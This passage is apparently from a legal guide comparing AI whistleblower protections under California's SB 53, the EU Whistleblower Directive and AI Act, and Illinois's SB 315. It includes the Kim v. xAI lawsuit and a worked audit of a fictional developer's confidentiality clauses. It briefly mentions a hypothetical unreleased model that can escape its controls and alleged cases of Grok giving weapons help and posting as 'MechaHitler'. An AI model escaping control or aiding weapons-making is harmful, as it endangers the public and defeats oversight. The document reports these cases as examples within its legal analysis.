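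Larkmoor's handling of the biological-weapons report failed SB 53 because two monthly updates were missing, but it would do better under EU law. The company acknowledged the report after two days, so its feedback was due by 12 May. On 8 May it told the reporter that it had added the missing test to the file and was repeating the test. The only weakness is that Larkmoor gave no reasons for that response.

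The Directive lets employees report to a national authority without reporting internally first. Member states must encourage internal reporting, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. A contract that makes internal reporting compulsory therefore conflicts with the Directive, as it does with section 1107.1. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

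**Public disclosure.** SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, but the Directive protects some. Employees may go public if they have reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

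These conditions fit a catastrophic AI risk fairly well. If an engineer in Dublin has good grounds to believe that a model on sale in Europe gives expert help with a pathogen, in breach of EU law, she can tell a journalist without waiting three months. But the Directive would not protect her if she went public about a minor paperwork breach just because the authority had taken six weeks to reply.

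Under EU law, only the staff authorised to handle reports may learn a whistleblower's identity, or any detail that could reveal it, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents or a legal investigation requires disclosure. SB 53 has no such express rule.

The Directive bans threatened and attempted retaliation as well as completed acts. Its examples include dismissal, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry and cancelling a contract for services. The ban on cancelling contracts could help outside evaluators. If a tester in Berlin reports a developer and it cancels her firm's contract in response, that is retaliation under the Directive, but SB 53 does not protect her firm.

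In court, the employee has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds.

### What the Directive does to confidentiality agreements

People who report in line with the Directive do not violate any restriction on disclosing information, including trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. An engineer in Dublin could send an authority the result of a failed safety test, but would struggle to justify sending the model's weights as well. The protection does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking a colleague's account to get the evidence.

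The Directive requires member states to ensure that no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" waives or limits the rights it grants. This rule has no exception for older agreements, so it avoids the uncertainty about SB 53's effect on a contract signed in 2023. A duty to notify the company before reporting would also be ineffective, because it limits the right to report.

A clause can be ineffective without being illegal to include, but member states must penalise anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting. "Hinder" is closer to "impede" in the US securities rule than to "prevents" in section 1107.1. National law determines whether merely having staff sign an overbroad template counts as an attempt to hinder reporting, so the auditor should record a legal risk and ask a local lawyer.

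The Directive does not affect national rules on classified information and legal privilege, or member states' responsibility for national security. A developer with defence contracts in Europe may therefore be able to justify a restriction that would otherwise conflict with the Directive. As with federal contracts under SB 53, the auditor should ask to see the rule the company relies on.

### How the AI Act came under the Directive

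The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the Act's timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the chapters that start on other dates. Chapter IX, which contains Article 87, is not on that list, so Article 87 took effect on the general date.

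On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the whistleblower protection in Article 87. The amending text goes straight from changes to Article 77 to changes to Article 95. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, also shows Article 87 unchanged.

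The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the following year, the Directive did not automatically protect an employee who reported a developer for breaking them. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to potential whistleblowers that people who broke non-disclosure agreements to report breaches of the Act had "no legal protection against retaliation".

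That warning was too sweeping. The Directive already protected reports about its listed areas, so an employee could safely have reported that a chatbot was leaking European users' personal data. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued that the product-safety rules might also cover some AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. His argument is plausible for a model built into a toy, but weaker for one offered only as an online service. Some national laws, including Ireland's and France's, already protected certain reports of danger.

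An auditor looking at a past dismissal should therefore note when the employee made the report. A report made after 2 August 2026 can concern an earlier breach, because Article 87 applies to the reporting and not only to new breaches. It is unclear whether Article 87 helps an employee who reported in June 2026 and lost their job in September. A national law that lists the EU acts it covers may not include the AI Act. Because Article 87 applies directly, a court should try to read such a list as including the Act, but a lawyer should check whether the legislature has added it.

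### Which dangers breach the AI Act

The need for a legal breach limits EU whistleblower protection less than it seems to. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares frontier AI laws and describes the EU rules as requiring developers to assess and mitigate risks. SB 53's TFAIA mostly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it instead. If Larkmoor left its pathogen filter off for a customer in France, failing to control that danger could breach the AI Act, even if Larkmoor's own framework never mentioned filters.

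European law also covers some risks that SB 53 leaves out. METR lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address under the EU's code of practice, while SB 53 excludes cyberattacks directed by a human. The EU rules have no equivalent of SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. They generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold.

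The AI Act's main gap is the period before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An engineer who discovers that an unreleased model can escape its controls may therefore know of an enormous danger that doesn't breach the Act. She has a stronger claim to protection if Larkmoor is about to release the model in Europe without the required risk assessment, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. If Larkmoor intends to use the model only inside its San Francisco office, the Directive may not protect her, but SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported the same danger.

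### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these developers' duties under the AI Act, so the office is usually a more useful recipient of reports than a national authority. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

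The office launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model developer can submit documents and reports anonymously in any EU language. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions and receive news without giving their names. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines:

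| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | Seven working days |
| Say whether the office has power to handle the case | Fourteen working days |
| Give feedback on follow-up | Three months, or six in exceptional cases |

The tool accepts some reports that the Directive doesn't cover. According to AIWI's guide to the tool, the office can assess and answer a concern even if it doesn't amount to a breach of law. But someone who reports a danger without reasonable grounds to believe that it breaches EU law has only the office's promise of confidentiality, and the Directive won't protect them if their employer identifies and dismisses them. SB 53's anonymous channel poses a similar risk, since it is open to people who lack the reasonable cause they would need to sue.

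An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's reporting tool, but with little legal protection. The AI Office isn't the California Attorney General or a US federal authority, so section 1107.1 does not protect a report to it. The older section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law, and it is doubtful whether a foreign body counts as a "government agency" under it. A contract that forbids San Francisco staff to contact the AI Office could therefore pass an SB 53 audit. AIWI suggests that US-based employees may be able to get protection through the SEC, but they would have to file a separate report there about a securities issue.

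### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers whistleblowing in Measure 8.3 of the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people managing systemic risks take a balanced approach.

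The measure gives seven examples of what indicates such a culture, and four of them bear on an audit of whistleblowing:

- anonymous surveys show that staff know the reporting channels and feel comfortable raising concerns;
- staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example on its website;
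- the company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

These indicators are examples joined by "and/or", not separate duties. METR writes that signatories "commit to inform their workers annually" of the policy, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the ban on retaliation as a commitment. Both descriptions go further than the Code's wording. If Larkmoor had signed the Code but sent no yearly message, the auditor should record an observation. A signatory that could show none of the indicators would be in a much weaker position.

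The example about retaliation is nevertheless broader than SB 53. It applies to "any person" who obtained the information through work for the signatory, including a contractor in California, and it covers systemic risks that involve no breach of law. But it doesn't give the contractor a right to sue. The Code states that Measure 8.3 doesn't affect anyone's rights or duties under the Directive, so a company can't satisfy the Directive just by signing the Code.

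The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

Signatories must keep records of their risk-management measures and key decisions so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the chapter. An auditor should ask for the records on Measure 8.3. These may include staff surveys, which are better evidence than any policy of whether people trust the reporting channel.

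### Staff in Dublin, Paris and Zurich

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but different rules determine whether its staff are protected. A San Francisco engineer may know that their company has clearly breached the AI Act and still have no practical way to enforce the Directive against an employer in California.

METR writes that the Directive gives enforceable protection to employees "whose contracts are governed by EU law". This is a useful shorthand, but an auditor should not rely only on which law the contract names. In EU countries, the Rome I Regulation generally lets an employer and employee choose the law of their contract, but their choice cannot remove protections that cannot be waived by contract in the country where the employee usually works. An engineer who usually works in Dublin therefore keeps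 those protections under Irish law, even if the contract names California law. A temporary posting abroad does not change the country where someone usually works.

Suppose Larkmoor opens offices in Dublin, Paris and Zurich and also hires a freelance tester in Berlin.

| Person | Law the contract names | Protection under EU-based law | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer working in Dublin | California | Yes, through Irish law | Doubtful |
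| Engineer working in Paris | France | Yes, through French law | Probably none |
| Engineer working in Zurich | Switzerland | Probably none | Probably none |
| San Francisco engineer spending three months in Dublin | California | Probably none | Yes, if covered |
| Freelance tester in Berlin | California | Uncertain | None, unless legally an employee |

Whether SB 53 applies in the first row is doubtful because LawAI's test is which law governs the contract, here California's, while METR describes the protected employees as "California-based". The freelance tester's position in Europe is uncertain because the special rule in Rome I covers only employees. She belongs to a group the Directive protects, but the company could argue that she validly chose California law, and a court would have to decide whether German whistleblower law overrides that choice.

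Switzerland is outside the EU and has no general whistleblower law for private employers; its parliament rejected a bill in 2020. Swiss courts usually expect employees to raise a problem with their employer first, then with an authority, and with the public only as a last resort. An employee whose dismissal was abusive can get up to six months' pay but not their job back. Several frontier developers have offices in Zurich, and a safety researcher there may know as much about a dangerous model as colleagues in San Francisco or Dublin but has far less protection. She could still report through the AI Office's tool. If her contract were with Larkmoor's Irish subsidiary and named Irish law, she might have a claim under that law, so the auditor should read the contract before assuming she has none.

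The auditor should ask for a list of workers by country, showing where each person usually works, which company employs or engages them, and which law their contract names. The list should include people who work from home, because a company with no French office may still employ someone in Lyon.

### Uneven national laws

Member states have implemented the Directive at different speeds and in different ways. In March 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million, and four other countries smaller sums, for implementing it late. The main differences for an auditor now are in what employees may report and how.

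Ireland and France both protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Irish law covers reports based on a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. French law covers reports of threats to the public interest, if the person reports in good faith and without direct payment. Neither requires a risk of anything close to 50 casualties. A Dublin engineer who reports a dangerous unreleased model could therefore have protection under Irish law even if the AI Act doesn't apply to the model. Irish law also voids any part of an agreement that prohibits or restricts a protected disclosure.

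Countries also differ on anonymous reports, because the Directive lets each one decide whether companies must accept them. Irish law generally doesn't require the recipient of an anonymous report to follow it up unless the recipient considers this appropriate. German law encourages companies to handle such reports but doesn't require them to provide an anonymous channel. But in every member state, anonymous whistleblowers whom the company later identifies have the same protection from retaliation as those who gave their names.

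A single global hotline run from California may be enough in some EU countries but not in others. The Directive counts workers in each legal entity rather than across the group. If Larkmoor's Irish subsidiary has 120 workers and its French one has 30, only the Irish subsidiary needs a reporting channel under the Directive. An outside vendor may run the channel. Entities with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, but the Directive gives no such permission to larger ones. The Commission has read this as requiring larger subsidiaries to have their own channels, while Germany lets a subsidiary use its parent company's.

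### Where California goes further

| | Section 1107.1 | The Directive and Article 87 | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Covered employees | Almost anyone with a work connection | EU |
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if catastrophic | No, unless national law adds it | California |
| Danger from an unreleased model | Yes, if catastrophic | Often outside the AI Act | California |
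| Public disclosure | No | Yes, on conditions | EU |
| Who needs an internal channel | Large frontier developers | Private entities with 50 or more workers | EU |
| Anonymous reports | The internal channel must accept them | Each country decides | California |
| Updates | Every month | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months | California, except on acknowledgement |
| Board oversight | Reports and responses go to officers and directors every quarter | No such rule | California |
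| Secrecy of identity | No express rule | Only authorised staff may know | EU |
| Older agreements | Doubtful until the company enforces or renews them | Cannot limit the right to report | EU |
| Proof of retaliation | Employee must first show that the report contributed to it | Court presumes it after a report and harm | EU at this first step |

California's most important advantage over the Directive's minimum is that SB 53 protects employees who report lawful dangers, though Irish law is stronger on this point. This protection matters most before a model is released, when employees may be the only people who know what it can do. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws cover dangers to public safety however they arise, and treats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as a lower standard that legislators could fall back on.

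California's rules on internal reporting are also stricter after a report has arrived. In the EU, a company could acknowledge a report on the seventh day and then send nothing for three months, even if the report concerned a model due for release in two weeks. SB 53 would require at least two updates in that time, and the directors would see the report every quarter until the case closed. The Directive does not require a compliance department to pass serious warnings on to directors.

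A company that uses one process worldwide has to reconcile sharing reports quarterly with the Directive's rule on identity. If a report from Dublin contains details that identify its author, giving the full text to directors who aren't authorised to handle reports could breach Irish law. Larkmoor could send the board the summary suggested earlier, without those details, or ask the author for consent. It could also leave Dublin reports out, since SB 53 probably doesn't require it to share reports from people who aren't covered employees. The directors would then know less about the company's risks.

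The agreements need a similar adjustment. The exception suggested earlier allows reports to "any government authority", which should include the AI Office, though an employee might not realise that an EU body counts. It says nothing about the public. A media policy that bans all contact with journalists can be lawful for Larkmoor's San Francisco staff but cannot override the rights of its staff in Dublin and Paris. Agreements and policies for staff in EU countries could add:

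> "Government authority" includes the European Commission and its AI Office. You may also make information about a breach of law public if you reported it to an authority and nobody took proper action in time, or if you reasonably believe the breach may be an emergency or cause irreversible harm.

This wording is simpler than the Directive and omits the cases where an authority is colluding with the company or would probably do nothing. A local lawyer should add those cases and any wider rights under national law. Larkmoor would also need to change its media policy, or an employee who read only that document would still believe every conversation with a journalist was forbidden.

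## What a breach costs and who can require an audit

Section 1107.1 sets no fine for a breach. It leaves enforcement mostly to covered employees, who can sue and ask for an injunction, and it makes their cases easier to win than most employment claims. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so an audit will usually happen because the company, or someone with leverage over it, wants one.

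### Proving retaliation

In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a retaliation case has two steps. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that their report was a "contributing factor" in what the developer did to them. The report need not be the main reason.

The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had not reported. This standard requires showing that a claim is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

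Suppose a Larkmoor engineer tells her manager that the pathogen filter is off, and a month later Larkmoor dismisses her along with 40 other people. An email in which the manager suggests adding "the filter person" to the redundancy list would probably establish that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. If Larkmoor argues that it would have cut her job anyway and the jury thinks that is 60% likely, Larkmoor loses, because it must show that this was highly probable. Larkmoor would have a much better defence if her name had been on the redundancy list before she reported the problem.

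Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets nearly the same test for cases under section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to prove that the employer's stated reason for acting against them was false. Courts will probably read section 1107.1 the same way.

An auditor can't decide whether a dismissal was retaliatory, but can ask for a list of everyone on the register who has been dismissed, demoted or refused a promised share grant since 1 January 2026. For each person, the auditor compares the date of the first document proposing the action with the date of any report the company knew about. If the document came after the report, the auditor should record a legal risk.

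### Injunctions, fees and the missing damages

A dismissed employee may be unable to wait years for a trial. Subdivision (h) lets covered employees ask a superior court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, such as an order to reinstate them until the case ends. California judges normally weigh how likely the applicant is to win and which side would suffer more. Section 1107.1 sets a lower standard, requiring the judge to grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred.

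The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If the engineer has already found a better-paid job, her own loss is small, but the other 309 people on Larkmoor's register may still have concluded from her dismissal that reporting ends careers. Staff surveys and an auditor's interview notes could become evidence of that fear, so the auditor and the company should agree in advance on who may see them.

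An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction, so Larkmoor might have to keep paying the engineer while it challenges the order. It could still discipline her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

The court may order the developer to pay a successful plaintiff's reasonable attorney's fees, but the section does not provide for fees to a developer that wins. Fees matter most in a dispute over a clause, where the employee may have lost no money and would otherwise struggle to pay a lawyer.

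Section 1107.1 doesn't mention back pay or damages. An employee would probably have to claim them through California's general law on wrongful dismissal, which can also allow punitive damages. Subdivision (j) preserves such claims by making the section's remedies cumulative with those in other state laws.

### Whether the $1 million penalty applies

Published summaries disagree about whether SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million covers breaches of the whistleblower duties. The text that the California Legislature enacted shows that it doesn't. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that does one of four things:

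- fails to publish or transmit a document that the TFAIA requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the TFAIA forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The four breaches listed in the penalty provision are all breaches of the TFAIA, and the provision doesn't mention section 1107.1. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally may help with an unclear word, but it is a weak basis for adding a fifth breach to the list. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and smaller frontier developers don't face it even if they breach the TFAIA.

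The Institute for Law and AI's $10,000 figure matches the penalty in section 1102.5, which is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation and goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. It is a better guide than $1 million, but the penalty covers only reports that section 1102.5 protects. It would be available if Larkmoor dismissed an engineer for reporting that the company broke the TFAIA, but there is probably no fixed penalty for dismissing her over a report of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, which is the kind of disclosure SB 53 newly protects.

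A breach of the whistleblower provisions can still lead indirectly to the $1 million penalty. A developer must describe in its framework the internal governance practices that ensure the framework is implemented, and it may include its reporting channel among them. If Larkmoor promises in its framework that staff can raise safety concerns without retaliation, and then punishes someone for doing so, it has failed to comply with its own framework. The auditor should flag each such promise in the framework, because breaking it could turn a Labor Code problem into a TFAIA violation as well.

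### Challenging a clause when nobody has been punished

Many silencing clauses go unenforced for years. The SEC has fined companies over such clauses, but SB 53 gives no regulator an express power to do the same. Whether a covered employee can challenge such a clause in court depends on how much of section 1107.1 is about retaliation.

A developer would point to the burden-of-proof rule, which assumes an "action against the covered employee", and to the injunction passage that refers to "the claim of the retaliation". It could add that the section doesn't declare any contract void.

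The employee has the better argument that she can sue without having been punished. Subdivision (a) bans entering into a silencing contract, so the developer violates it by signing one. Fees are available for "a violation of this section", which includes the bans on silencing as well as the ban on retaliation. An injunction requires reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and no one needs to have lost a job. If only punished employees could sue, the ban on contracts would do little for employees whose contracts keep them from reporting anything, because the company would have no reason to punish them.

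Other state laws offer further routes:

- The Code of Civil Procedure lets a party to a contract ask a court to declare their rights under it, even if nobody has broken it.
- The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf over breaches of the Labor Code. The workers in *Doe v. Google* used it to challenge confidentiality rules.
- The unfair competition law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction and up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act.

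PAGA sets a default penalty for breaches of Labor Code duties that have no penalty of their own, normally $100 for each affected employee in each pay period. If all 310 of Larkmoor's covered employees had signed a silencing clause and Larkmoor paid them every two weeks, the maximum for a year would be 310 × 26 × $100 = $806,000. Under the unfair competition law, counting each signed agreement once, the maximum would be 310 × $2,500 = $775,000. Courts can award much less. PAGA also requires that an employee has suffered a breach, and a court might decide that an employee who never wanted to report anything hasn't.

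PAGA gives developers a reason to commission an audit. It generally caps the penalty at 15% of the maximum if the employer had taken all reasonable steps to comply before it received notice of the claim. For Larkmoor, that would reduce the maximum penalty from $806,000 to $120,900. An audit report would help Larkmoor prove that it had taken those steps, if it had acted on the report. If the report identified the clause and Larkmoor then did nothing for a year, the report would help the employees instead.

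| Breach | Who can act | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing clause that nobody has enforced | Covered employees; Attorney General | Attorney's fees; possibly PAGA or unfair-competition penalties |
| Retaliation for reporting a breach of law | The employee | Lost pay and damages; attorney's fees; up to $10,000 under section 1102.5 |
| Retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law | The employee | Probably lost pay and damages; attorney's fees |
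| No notice of rights | Covered employees; Attorney General | Attorney's fees; possibly unfair-competition penalties, but not PAGA, which excludes notice duties |
| Broken promise about whistleblowing in a large developer's framework | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |

None of these sums is large for a company with billions in revenue. The injunction is probably the more serious threat, because a court could stop Larkmoor from using an agreement that every employee has signed, and the case would be public.

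### The Attorney General's reports

Official figures on how employees use SB 53 should begin to appear in 2027. "Beginning January 1, 2027", the Attorney General must report each year on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The wording doesn't make clear whether the first report is due on that day or later that year.

The report will be of limited use to an auditor. It will contain only anonymised totals, so it won't name the companies with unlawful agreements. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's confidentiality. It won't count reports to managers or federal authorities, so a low total could mean that there were few dangers, that companies handled most of them internally, or that staff were afraid to report them.

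The Office of Emergency Services must publish a similar yearly report on critical safety incidents, which is useful to compare with the Attorney General's. If developers reported a dozen incidents but no covered employee reported anything to the Attorney General, an auditor would have more reason to test whether staff know they can.

Court decisions would settle what "prevents" means and whether unenforced clauses count, so auditors should search for new cases under section 1107.1 before each review.

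### Kim v. xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim's lawsuit shows how the older law handles the kind of dispute SB 53 addresses. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Kim in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, makes five claims against xAI and SpaceX, including retaliation under section 1102.5 and wrongful dismissal, but none under section 1107.1. Kim lost his job on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

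No court has tested Kim's account of his dismissal from xAI. He says he joined the company in April 2024 and began complaining that December that it put too few resources into safety. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He moved to the safety team full-time in July, after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. By his account, he sent the legal department a report on racial bias in the model in August and updated Elon Musk on the project on 12 September. Three days later his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting.

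Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, states that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The complaint records one explanation from the company's side, Ba's statement to Kim that the safety project was "not working out". If xAI can show that it ended the project because of poor results, it has a defence. But Kim says that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, objected to the dismissal and later told him that Ba kept changing the reason for it.

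xAI could also argue that Kim was warning about bad policy, not illegal conduct. Section 1102.5 covers only suspected breaches of law, and Kim's examples are open to dispute. One is a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to someone who the provider knows intends violence. Another is a California provision stating that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which xAI could describe as a statement of principle and not a rule that a company can break.

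SB 53 would remove this difficulty for part of Kim's case. If the same events happened now, he would not need to name a broken law to be protected for telling Ba that Grok might help someone make a biological weapon, though he would still have to meet SB 53's standard for a catastrophic danger. He would be a covered employee on any reading after he moved to the safety team, but his status would be arguable for the earlier period when he ran research tools.

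Section 1107.1 would not protect Kim's work on racial bias, because biased answers are not a catastrophic risk. That could weaken a claim under the new law, since his last reports before the dismissal were about bias. He would have to show that his earlier weapons warnings contributed to Ba's decision. Employees often raise several concerns at once, only some of which SB 53 covers, so a lawyer for someone in Kim's position today would probably plead both sections.

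### Illinois's yearly audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, and most of it copies SB 53. Its whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

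These audits don't directly cover the whistleblower duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which deals with safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The whistleblower duties are in section 20, so an Illinois auditor could approve a developer whose confidentiality agreements stop its safety researchers from reporting concerns.

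There is some overlap, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a working channel for reporting problems is an obvious control. If the framework describes that channel, the auditor has to check that the developer complies with it. But the statute doesn't require the auditor to read employment agreements, and an auditor who is short of time might skip them.

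The Illinois rules for auditors are still a useful model for a voluntary review in California. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require confidentiality or on-site reading. The report must explain the method, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary. From 2028, reviewers in California can read these reports for evidence about a developer's controls.

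Another part of the Illinois law will help sooner. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, so the list will offer an outside check on which companies SB 53 covers. A company missing from the list may still be covered, because it may have failed to file or may not operate in Illinois.

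### Is Illinois's anonymous process stronger?

California's section 1107.1(e) already requires large developers to run an anonymous process with monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Illinois's whistleblower protections repeat these requirements almost word for word and differ from California's in other ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly cites the requirements as an example of Illinois going beyond California.

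| | California, section 1107.1 | Illinois, section 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous process | Monthly updates, quarterly sharing, exclusion of the accused | The same |
| Telling the state's emergency agency about a danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Protected |
| Models that count | All foundation models | Frontier models only |
| Theft of weights that causes only financial loss | A critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident, unless it is harm from a catastrophic risk |
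| Special burden of proof, attorney's fees and injunctions | Yes | None in the Act |

Illinois has corrected one of SB 53's oddities by adding the emergency agency to the list of recipients, but its enforcement is weaker. The Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, do not apply to violations of section 20, just as California's do not apply to violations of section 1107.1. The Act also states that it creates no private right to sue.

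An Illinois employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which allows lawsuits. SB 315 amended that Act to protect anyone who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a breach of the new law. The Act already protected employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That protection has no threshold of 50 casualties and isn't limited to safety staff. A software engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 may therefore have better protection in Chicago than in San Francisco for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

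A developer can use the same exception for staff in both states if it covers any safety danger and any government authority, as the wording suggested earlier does. The yearly notice needs more work because the recipients and the hotline differ between the states.

### Who can ask for a review in California

The September 2025 amendments removed independent audits from SB 53, and California's 2026 measures on AI auditing don't require them for employment agreements. AB 1405's registry is for people who assess AI systems, so an auditor who only reads contracts and notices probably doesn't need to register. An auditor who also tests a model against the developer's safety framework should check the registry's rules first. SB 813 concerns outside verification of AI systems, so it is a poor basis for demanding to see a severance agreement.

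Pressure for a review is more likely to come from people with a stake in the company. Directors can order one, and they have a reason to, because the quarterly reports they receive cover what employees have disclosed but not what the agreements stopped them from disclosing. A large customer or investor could require a review by contract. The Attorney General could also make one a condition of settling a case.

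A company buying a frontier developer has a particularly strong reason to review the developer's agreements and its dismissals of safety staff before signing. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, five months after Kim's dismissal. Kim's complaint names SpaceX as a defendant and alleges that it took on xAI's liabilities.

### Proposals that could change the answer

The governor's November 2026 proposals for mandatory independent oversight could lead to compulsory audits in California. For those audits to cover whistleblower duties, a bill would need to name the Labor Code chapter expressly. A bill requiring an audit of "compliance with the TFAIA" would miss section 1107.1, which is in the Labor Code, and would leave the same gap as the Illinois law.

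AB 1, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan's bill of December 2026, would lower the compute threshold in the TFAIA's definition of a frontier developer. The whistleblower provisions in section 1107 use that definition, so the silencing ban and the notice duty would apply to more companies without any amendment to section 1107.1. They would newly cover a developer that has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill is at the start of the legislative process, and California committees normally can't hear a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so its text may change a good deal before any vote.

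Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover employees, former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, without SB 53's casualty threshold. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where they could win reinstatement and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights, so a company could not use a silencing clause as a defence. The bill would not require a yearly notice, an anonymous channel or an audit, so SB 53 would still be stricter about what a company has to set up.

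Supporters also tried to add the proposal to the defence policy bill for 2027. If the Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so an auditor should check whether any federal AI law that passes leaves state whistleblower protections in place.

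## A worked audit of one developer's documents

An auditor applying these criteria has to decide what each clause does, how strong the evidence is, and what to write when the law is unclear. In this example, set in January 2027, an auditor reviews three documents from Larkmoor AI, a fictional developer. The clauses, staff and figures below are also fictional.

### The sample clauses

Larkmoor introduced this confidentiality agreement in 2023:

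> You will not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside Larkmoor, during or after your employment, without Larkmoor's written consent. Confidential Information includes the design, testing and safety of Larkmoor's models.

It has no exception for reports to authorities. Of the 310 people on the register, 190 signed it between 2023 and 2025. Larkmoor says it stopped using the form on 31 December 2025, but one engineer signed it in February 2026 because a recruiter sent her an old file. (Another 94 people signed an earlier version, which this example leaves out.)

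An offer letter replaced the agreement in January 2026, and 25 covered employees have signed it. It defines confidential information in the same way:

> You will keep Confidential Information secret from everyone outside Larkmoor. This letter does not stop you from reporting possible violations of law to a government agency, and you do not need our permission to do so.

Seven covered employees signed a separation agreement during their last week of work in 2026, in return for severance pay:

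> Before you make any report about Larkmoor to a government agency or anyone else, you will give the legal department ten working days' written notice. You give up any award that an agency offers for information about Larkmoor.

Larkmoor uses the same forms for its staff in Dublin.

### The results

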